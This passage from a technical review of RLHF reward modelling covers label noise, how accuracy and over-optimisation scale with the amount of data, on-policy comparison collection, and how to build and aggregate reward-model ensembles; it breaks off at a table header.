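The bounds assume that both labellers come from the same group as the people who labelled the test set. Bai and colleagues instead measured agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers, which was only about 63% on 320 comparisons. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the crowdworkers also agreed with one another about 63% of the time, the ceiling would be at most 75%, and accuracy would have to fall below the logarithmic fit before the data grew much more than tenfold.

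To estimate the ceiling, a developer needs at least two independent labels on some comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public datasets that include comparisons with several labels: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The agreement rate is a better basis for the estimate than the average size of the majority, which overestimates the ceiling when each comparison has few labels. Suppose people are evenly split on every comparison, so the true ceiling is 50%. With three labels each, a quarter of the comparisons will be unanimous by chance and the rest will split two to one, so the average majority will be 75%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a related bias in emotion labels.

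More careful labelling can raise the accuracy ceiling only if labellers disagree out of carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some disagreement reflects real differences in values, and that some labels record no preference because the labeller had none before being asked. Better instructions may reduce misreadings but won't resolve differences in taste.

Random label noise has different effects in training and in testing. Suppose a share p of the labels, chosen at random, are reversed. In training, this shrinks a clear majority for A but still leaves a majority, so the reward model can learn the right order with more data. It needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much when preferences are weak, which is 2.8 times as much with 20% of the labels wrong and 6.3 times with 30%. In a test set, the same noise lowers the score however good the model is. A reward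 model that is right 85% of the time will score only 74.5% if 15% of the test labels are wrong.

Shen and colleagues reversed labels on purpose and found that accuracy held up fairly well until 30 to 40% of them were wrong, though the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. At 30%, most of their models kept at least 90% of their peak accuracy, but the 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF kept only 79%. If its peak was around 70%, that leaves it at about 55%, hardly better than guessing. The reversals were random, and random errors do less harm than a bias that many labelers share.

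A dataset can also grow without adding much new information. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of enlarging a dataset drawn from 11,000 mathematics questions. One used all the questions and increased the solutions to each from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total. Both started at 55,000 solutions, and at matched sizes, more questions consistently beat more solutions per question. They measured this by best-of-n sampling on a mathematics test, and the labels marked answers as right or wrong rather than recording preferences. The same test is easy to run on preference data, by holding the total number of pairs fixed and varying how many prompts they come from.

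When the model is too small, a larger one trained on the same data will score higher, and its accuracy will keep rising for longer as data is added. The clearest case is the *WorldPM* results on mathematics and code, where a developer who had tried only the smallest model would have concluded that the data was useless. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) likewise found that, with enough data, the validation loss of its reward models fell as a power law in the number of parameters. On subjective test sets, though, *WorldPM* found little difference at first between models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

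Part of the reason was that the models came to rely less on length as they trained, which lowered their accuracy on test sets whose labelers preferred longer answers. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the StackExchange comparisons where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose steadily. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one on most of these test sets. More training data still brought no improvement, which they leave as an open question.

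The public datasets in *Skywork-Reward-V2* include another example of a test set unlike the training data. Training on a release of 55,000 votes from the chatbot comparison website gave a score of 67.1 on a benchmark made of votes from the same site. A release of 100,000 votes raised that score to 69.4, but the average over all seven benchmarks fell from 62.5 to 61.7. A developer's decision to collect more votes could therefore depend on which score they checked. To distinguish this problem from other causes of a plateau, a developer needs to plot accuracy against the amount of training data twice, first on held-out comparisons from the training source and then on comparisons from the intended use. If only the second curve is flat, more data from the same source won't help.

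### More labels or better ones

A learning curve requires a test set that shares no prompts with the training data. About 8,000 comparisons are enough to measure an accuracy near 72% to within one point. The developer then trains separate reward models on, for example, a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, with each sample containing the smaller ones. Changing only the random seed moved accuracy by about 0.3 points in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, so it is worth training two or three models at each size. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that each doubling of the data covers the same distance.

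The fit of Bai and colleagues is a straight line on such a plot, whereas a curve that is levelling off rises less with each doubling of the data. Suppose the accuracies at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 comparisons are 64.0, 66.0, 67.2, 67.9 and 68.3%. The gains are 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 points, each roughly 0.6 times the one before. If this continues, the next doubling will add 0.24 points and all further doublings together about 0.6, so the curve will level off near 68.9%. At 50 cents per label, the 80,000 extra comparisons needed for the next doubling would cost $40,000.

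The same curve can be used to work out how much to pay for better labels. If people relabel 10,000 of the comparisons more carefully and a new model trained on them reaches 67.2%, those labels are as useful as 20,000 ordinary ones, so a careful label is worth buying if it costs less than twice as much. If a model trained on 40,000 careful labels passes 68.9%, no number of ordinary labels would produce the same accuracy. The test set also needs careful labels, or the new model will lose points for disagreeing with the old mistakes.

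Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose to 71.4, which is within the variation between the sets. With notes on what a good answer should contain, it rose to 72.1. With the full procedure, in which they looked up facts and had code run, it reached 74.2. Human checking therefore helped most when the annotators had the means to find out which answer was right.

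Human labelling takes time. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents, and a team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. Liu and colleagues suggest spending part of a budget on human labels and the rest on cheaper labels from language models, which use the human labels as examples. At their assumed prices of 50 cents per human label and 5 cents per model label, $50,000 buys 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels.

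Paying several people to label the same comparison is usually a worse use of money than paying for labels on new comparisons. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. By the rule for random noise, this makes each comparison worth 1.7 times as much, but it costs three times as much. Even with very noisy labels, three labels never make a comparison worth more than 2.25 times as much as one label does. The calculation assumes a ready supply of new prompts and doesn't apply to the test set, where repeated labels are well worth having.

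If a dataset already has several labels per comparison, it makes sense to use all of them. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, and treated agreement between labelers as a sign of a strong preference. With about 30% fewer comparisons, it matched the standard method on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

The choice of pairs can matter as well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on only 82,000 comparisons and tried to avoid pairs that were too easy. It produced the worse answers by giving a strong language model a slightly altered question, so that they were fluent but off the point. Asking the model directly for subtle mistakes didn't work. Shen and colleagues used a simpler rule, picking pairs whose two answers were least alike. This often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to larger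 ones.

Free data may also replace some of the paid labels, though it is a better substitute when the reward model has to catch mistakes than when it has to predict taste. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,000 expert comparisons, and it scored 78.9% on a test of flawed answers. When they trained it on the StackExchange votes first, it reached 86.6%, beating the 83.4% it got from 800,000 ordinary comparisons without the votes. On votes from the chatbot website, the large dataset did better, scoring 66.2% against 64.9% for the small dataset plus StackExchange.

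Liu and colleagues recommend that developers stop buying comparisons when another million curated ones would raise accuracy by less than a chosen threshold, such as 0.3 points. Using training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues studied the separate question of how much a point of accuracy helps once a policy starts optimising against the reward model.

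## How more data changes resistance to over-optimisation

To find out how much extra data helps against over-optimisation, a developer has to optimise against reward models trained on different amounts of it.

### The 2022 data sweep

In their 2022 gold-reward experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters, trained it on different numbers of comparisons, and optimised against each version by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they also ran every combination of reward model size and data size.

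Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely raised the gold reward. Larger models needed about as many comparisons to pass this threshold, though they generally improved faster afterwards. The researchers note that other experiments inside OpenAI contradicted the finding about larger models, so it may be specific to this set-up.

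A small dataset also means few training steps, so too little training could have caused the threshold. To check, Gao and colleagues compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with a single pass over 8,000. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss down to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 to 0.655. The extra passes did not improve the gold reward after optimisation, but the extra comparisons raised it substantially. Current reward models do sometimes benefit from a second pass. Eight of the 18 best models trained for *RewardBench 2* (2025) were trained on their data twice.

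In the sweep, the coefficients α and β followed no clean pattern as the amount of data grew, so a developer can't calculate the curve for 100,000 comparisons from the curve for 10,000. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss tend to reach a similar gold reward at best-of-1,000, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

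Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for data size in September 2026, based on a simple selection problem. The problem starts with a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Before anyone knows the prompt, an annotator compares M pairs of responses from the pool. The policy then receives the comparison results and the prompt, and picks one relevant response. It may move at most K nats from a starting policy that ignores the rewards and so earns μ on average.

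The average gain over μ can never exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If log(1 + 2pM) is smaller, the comparisons contain too little to justify moving that far.

If every response is relevant to every prompt, then p = 1. With M = 1,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is log 2,001, or 7.6, and the data ceiling is σ√15.2, or 3.9σ. With a million comparisons the ceiling is 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises it by 38%. The table also gives the KL divergence at which the two limits are equal.

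| Comparisons | Ceiling, p = 1 | Limits meet at | Ceiling, p = 0.001 | Limits meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | 1.5σ | 1.1 nats |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 nats | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 nats | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |

Only the product pM matters, so a million comparisons at p = 0.001 have the same effect as 1,000 at p = 1. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another.

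### Why the ceiling holds

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality in information theory. For any quantity f, the average of f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Take the optimised policy as the first distribution, the starting policy as the second, and f = t × (reward − μ) for some positive number t. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so the reward of its pick is normally distributed and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

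gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side smallest, at σ√(2K).

For the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than to find the best relevant response among those in the comparisons. Call its height above μ Z, and set Z to zero if no such response is above μ. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × (reward − μ)) over the relevant responses in the comparisons. There are on average at most 2pM of these, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

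gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Neither argument depends on how anyone trains the reward model or on whether the labels contain random errors. Within this model, no training method can beat the ceiling.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. They use the M comparisons to compare every possible pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives the complete ranking. With p = 1, 1,000 comparisons rank 44 responses, the best of which is on average about 2.2σ above the mean. A million comparisons rank 1,414, and the best is about 3.3σ above it. For large M, the gain grows like σ√(2 log(p√(2M))), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. When the labels are noisy, they rank responses by the share of comparisons each one won, and the loss from misranking approaches zero as M grows.

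The law describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. The proxy in this construction is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising harder against it never lowers the expected gold reward. Trained reward models are worse estimates than this, so an experiment is needed to show whether their peaks follow the same law.

### The test

To test the law with their 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison website and generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter model. They paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had all 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on prompts outside the training data, at any n up to 8,192.

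Some repeat runs of the analysis used noisy labels, drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of these labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. Other runs replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which keeps all 8,192 answers and makes each one's probability proportional to e^(b × proxy reward), where a larger b means more optimisation. Tilting approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach.

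They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to each set of peaks, using four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
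| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, √log M also gave 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under both methods, and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The choice between √log M and log M is much closer. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better, but with exact labels, a statistical test favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between M = 600 and M = 300,000, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line, departing from one by at most 4% of its total rise.

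The choice between √log M and log M matters for large extrapolations. If the dataset grew another thousandfold, √log M predicts a further gain equal to 85% of the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, while log M predicts 111%. For the next doubling, the predictions are 9% and 11%, close enough that a developer can use either.

The close fit also makes a threshold like the one found at 2,000 comparisons in 2022 unlikely. The newer proxies were far larger and better pretrained than a 12-million-parameter model, which may be why even a few hundred comparisons helped.

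The test supports the shape of the law much more than its constants. Each fit had two free coefficients, so it didn't test the factor σ√2. Nobody measured p either. All the test answers were new to the reward models, so p has to represent how much learning about one answer carries over to others. Best-of-8,192 reaches 8.0 nats, where the data ceiling with p = 1 would pass the KL ceiling at about 1,500 comparisons. The peaks kept rising well beyond 1,500 comparisons, so either the effective p was below about 0.5% or the trained reward models were far below the ceiling. The gold rewards also weren't quite normally distributed. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, they leaned towards low scores, with fewer outstanding answers than the theory assumes.

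The training set grew only by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. A developer who collects more pairs on the same prompts may gain less, as Hou and colleagues found in mathematics. The experiment also included no policy training and no human labels.

### Setting the KL budget from the data

In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. If the budget is larger, the policy keeps moving beyond what the data supports, and an ordinary reward model's scores begin to mislead.

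With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can allow 2.3 more nats of divergence, whatever the value of p. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. If gold reward peaked at best-of-100 with 10,000 comparisons, a developer who now has 80,000 should look for the peak near best-of-800, which raises the divergence from 3.6 to 5.7 nats. A developer who has measured one peak doesn't need to know p, but that measurement has to come from the same kind of data and prompts.

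The rule is much harder to apply to reinforcement learning. It assumes that all divergence goes towards increasing the reward, but much of the divergence in PPO comes from changes unrelated to the reward. If a run peaks at 55 nats and the data grows eightfold, the rule adds only 2.1 nats, while the real peak could move much further. Until someone tests the rule on trained policies, it is safer to measure the peak again after each large addition of data.

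### Fresh comparisons against old ones

The ceiling applies when the annotator's pairs are fixed before any results come in. Using earlier results to choose later pairs can beat the full ranking described above. With exact labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,001 responses in 1,000 comparisons. That response is on average 3.2σ above the mean, compared with 2.2σ for the best of 44. The tournament saves comparisons by matching winners against winners. Collecting comparisons on an optimised policy's own outputs has a similar effect, because those outputs are already the better ones.

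Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculated how much fresh comparisons from the latest policy could help direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. To get within an error ε of the ideal policy, a method that only has comparisons from the starting policy may need on the order of C/ε² of them, where C is large if the starting policy rarely produces the outputs that the ideal policy favours. If each round of comparisons comes from the latest policy, about C × log(1/ε) are enough. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes 100 times as many old comparisons but only twice as many fresh ones. The figure for old comparisons is a worst case, and the theory assumes a simple class of policies that includes the ideal one.

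*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that when a reward model is too simple to be right everywhere, even unlimited comparisons like those it was trained on may not prevent over-optimisation. If a reward model has learned from short answers that longer is always better, it needs comparisons between longer answers to correct that rule, because more comparisons between short answers would only confirm it.

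The best evidence from human judges comes from Bai and colleagues (2022). They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from their early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early models, best-of-n outputs and policies from later rounds of reinforcement learning. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixed data. Since the datasets were equal in size, the advantage came from the mix of outputs being compared.

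Fresh comparisons are also harder to get right, because better answers are harder to tell apart. The final reward model in that project, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on comparisons from the early models, 70% on best-of-n outputs and 67% on outputs from the later policies. A drop in accuracy on each new round of test comparisons therefore doesn't by itself mean that the reward model is getting worse.

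*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed over-optimisation through four rounds of fresh comparisons. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO against it. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, including in runs whose reward model had learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons. Those runs used the same amount of data as the first round, so fresh data prevented the collapse without any increase in quantity.

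More data still helped, with reward models trained on all 4,000 comparisons doing best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But the experiment did not include a run with 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have occurred without newer data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every case. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models.

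The policy's starting point made a large difference, and restarting from the original policy in each round worked best. When PPO continued from the previous round's policy, the gold reward never recovered from the earlier over-optimisation, and its average stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This counts against the estimate by Gao and colleagues that splitting a run into k stages adds βd log k to the gain, because that estimate assumes each stage continues from the last. Stopping each stage before the gold reward peaks might avoid the problem, but these runs used a very weak KL penalty and went well past the peak.

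The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on up to 200,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger reward model trained on human feedback. The baseline collected every comparison from the starting policy. Other versions collected them from the latest policy, either retraining after every 25,600 comparisons or updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The most elaborate version also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and selected for labelling the pair of answers whose outcome the reward model predicted least consistently.

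All these versions beat the baseline. The most elaborate one needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline's performance with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million comparisons it would match the baseline with a billion, but they extrapolated this from fitted curves.

Returns to data are so flat that any method that makes the policy slightly better can appear to save a large amount of data. With p = 1, a tenfold increase from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the data ceiling by only about 10%, from 4.6σ to 5.1σ. The tenfold saving is still real for anyone paying per label, but it combines the effects of fresh outputs, a careful choice of pairs and a different training procedure. The training procedure mattered a great deal, because continuously updated policies collapsed after a while unless the researchers added a small positive constant to every training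 signal. The model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so any flaws in its preferences went undetected.

A developer who can't afford new labels can try reweighting the old ones to suit the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model partway through PPO, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy was more likely to produce. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, two such retrainings raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a gold model. The weighting may account for less of this gain than the figures suggest. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and in a single-seed comparison that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal. In one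 of the best settings, a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times more likely counted only about 10% more.

A policy's own outputs are sometimes the wrong place to collect preference data. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of its own answers or on pairs from a much stronger 72-billion-parameter model. The stronger model's pairs gave the better result on a chat benchmark, probably because its answers were better. DPO teaches the policy to produce the preferred answers, so it benefits directly from good examples. A reward model only has to score what the policy writes, so excellent answers from another model may be less useful for training it.

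*RewardBench 2* tested 17 reward models in PPO. Those built from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts produced similarly good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models with a different starting network or different training prompts produced much worse policies, even though some of these reward models had top benchmark scores. These mismatches mattered far less in best-of-16 sampling, where the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers across 113 reward models. Best-of-16 outputs are still close to those of the starting policy, with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats.

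Fresh comparisons are therefore most useful to a developer who plans a long run of reinforcement learning. A developer with 40,000 labels could reasonably use 10,000 on the starting policy's outputs and the rest on outputs from the latest policy, over two or three further rounds. In each round, the developer trains a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarts reinforcement learning from the original policy. Sampling outputs from several stages of training, as Bai and colleagues did, helps because a heavily optimised policy gives such similar answers that comparing them adds little to the reward model's training.

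## Building an ensemble and combining its scores

A developer building an ensemble has to decide how its members should differ, put their scores on one scale and choose a formula that combines them into a single reward. Memory and computing time limit the options, because the ensemble has to score every output the policy generates during reinforcement learning.

### What differs between members

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors cancel out on average, the gap between the gold reward of a policy trained on k members and the best achievable value shrinks as 1/√k, so using four times as many members halves the gap. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the optimum for their biased average.

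Changing the random seed is the least compute-intensive way to make ensemble members differ. Coste and colleagues built a finetune ensemble by training five copies of the same pretrained network on the same data, varying only the seed. This takes five fine-tuning runs instead of one, and each of their runs made five passes over 46,000 comparisons.

Members can also differ in their training settings. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) varied the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of the network's units that are switched off at random during training. Many developers already train models with several settings to find the best one, and the runners-up can serve as extra members without further training.

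Another option is to give each member different data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, lists several projects that did this by bootstrapping. For each member, the developer samples comparisons with replacement until the sample is as large as the dataset. Some comparisons are drawn more than once and about 37% are never drawn, so any mislabelled comparison is missing from roughly a third of the members. But each member learns from only 63% of the distinct comparisons, which lowers its accuracy by about 0.7 points according to the logarithmic fit of Bai and colleagues. For this reason, Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset.

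Ensemble members differ most when they are pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed determined each network's initial weights and the text it saw, since no run covered the whole collection of web pages. Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases when they shared a pretrained network, and in 40% when their networks came from separate pretraining runs. For the smallest models, the figures were 70% and 45%. Models picking at random would agree in 6% of cases.

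Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times just to build a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained networks, but even the largest is small by current standards. A developer could instead build the ensemble's members on public networks from different organisations. Those members would differ in accuracy and in their mistakes, and some would come from a different model family than the policy. *RewardBench 2* tested single reward models in PPO and found that this mismatch did much harm.

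### Putting the members on one scale

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores. Taking the mean across members combines these constants into one number, which shifts the scores of all outputs for a given prompt equally, so best-of-n sampling still picks the same output.

Taking the minimum score doesn't work when ensemble members have different zero points, because a member whose scores for a prompt all lie 10 points below the others' would always supply the minimum. The effect on a variance penalty is subtler. An output appears to cause more disagreement when the members with high zero points also happen to score it highly relative to their own zero points.

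Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem with an extra term in the training loss. For each comparison, the loss to minimise becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

The new term depends only on the sum of the two scores. If two summaries score 101.5 and 100.5, the sum is 202, and the penalty is 408 with η at 0.01, the value Eisenstein and colleagues used. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap but no penalty. Training therefore moves the midpoint of each pair of scores towards zero for every ensemble member.

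(The formula printed in the paper adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, which would drive the scores away from zero. In code it has to go into the loss, as it does in *RewardUQ*.)

One reason to keep η small is that the penalty can also squeeze a prompt's scores together a little. If a prompt has three outputs with scores of 2, 0 and −2, they are already centred, but the top two add up to 2 and the bottom two to −2. No shift can bring every pair's sum to zero, but moving the scores closer together reduces the penalty. Reward models trained on ratings of single outputs, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need the penalty because the ratings already determine where zero is.

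Centring the scores does not equalise their spread. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that different reward models had different reward scales. A member whose scores are spread twice as widely has twice the influence on the mean. A simple precaution is to score a sample of the starting policy's outputs with every member and divide each member's scores by their standard deviation on that sample.

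### The aggregation rule

Suppose five members give response A scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B scores of 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Four members score B lower than A, and the first scores B far too high. The table applies the five common aggregation rules to these scores, where m is the mean of the members' scores and v is their variance, the average squared distance from m.

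| Rule | Reward | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |
| Median | middle score | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − √v | 0.94 | −0.20 | A |
| Mean minus λ × variance, λ = 0.5 | m − λv | 1.00 | 0.22 | A |

For B, the squared distances from the mean of 1.2 are 7.84, 0.49, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.49. Their average is 1.964, so the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 lowers B's score by 0.98. For A, the variance is 0.004, so the penalty is only 0.002.

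Coste and colleagues call taking the minimum score "worst-case optimisation" and applying a variance penalty "uncertainty-weighted optimisation". They point out that the mean doesn't protect against a single bad member, since in an ensemble of five, a policy that adds 5 points to one member's score still gains a full point of reward. Under the minimum, the policy gains nothing unless every member's score ends up above the old minimum, and one member that doesn't overrate the output is enough to prevent that. The median protects more than the mean but less than the minimum, because a policy has to inflate three of the five scores to move it far.

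Cautious rules can reject a good response when one member scores it far too low. For example, a response C might receive scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.0. The mean (1.40) and the median (2.0) both rank it above A. The minimum is −1.0, the mean minus the standard deviation is 0.20 and the variance penalty gives 0.68, so these three rules choose A, even though four of the five members score C much higher.

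If no member is wildly wrong and all of them err by similar random amounts, the mean is the most precise rule. With five members and independent, normally distributed errors, the error of the mean has a standard deviation 0.45 times that of a single member. The factor is 0.54 for the median and 0.67 for the minimum, ignoring the minimum's constant downward shift. This may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually at or near the top. They measured how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy. The win rates with separately pretrained members of the largest size were 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. With the smallest members, the two most cautious rules slightly beat the mean, at 73.1% and 72.7% against 72.1%.

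The choice of λ in the variance penalty can change which response wins. In the example, setting λ to 0.1 gives B a score of 1.004 and A a score of 0.9996, so the overrated response narrowly wins again. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n and found that most reasonable values worked well in their set-up. The right value also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking. A penalty based on the standard deviation doesn't need this adjustment.

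A variance penalty can also be too large. If the first member's score for B rises from 4 to 10 and the others don't change, the mean rises to 2.4 but the variance rises to 14.4. The reward at λ = 0.5 then drops to −4.8, well below 0.4, the lowest score from any member. In general, once a member's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, raising it further lowers the reward.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula that avoids this and has three of the older rules as special cases. They imagine an adversary who wants the output to look bad. The adversary may give more weight to the harsher members, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

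−β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k],

where r₁ to r_k are the members' scores, and this becomes the reward. If β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the harshest member and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula begins with m − v/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and continues with smaller corrections for scores that aren't normally distributed. With β = 1, the full formula gives B a reward of 0.71, while the variance penalty alone gives 0.22. The full formula can never fall below the lowest score.

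Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that λ no longer needs tuning. The earlier experiments make this doubtful, because Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 with λ = 0.1, whereas the suggested rule would make λ 50. At that value, a variance of 0.02 would lower an output's score by one point, and the full formula would give almost the same score as taking the minimum. Hahami and colleagues do allow the two coefficients to differ, and they suspect that tuning λ has been compensating for members whose disagreement poorly predicts their errors.

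They also calculated how badly a small ensemble estimates the variance. For k members with normally distributed scores, the typical error is √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance. The error is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 20% would require 51 members. They therefore recommend the simple variance penalty for small ensembles, because the further corrections in the full formula are even harder to estimate.

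The mean is a sensible starting point, and the minimum is the first alternative because it needs no tuning. The variance penalty is worth the extra work when the developer can test several values of λ on trained policies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that the mean and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation performed about equally well.

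### Sharing one network

Five separate reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and PPO has to hold them in memory alongside the policy. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with even three separate models of this size. Several designs use less memory by keeping a single large network. The table shows how many parameters each design needs for k members. M is the number of parameters in the network, L the number in a scoring layer, and A the number in an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to the network.

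| Design | Parameters to store | Passes through the network per output | Can members disagree? |
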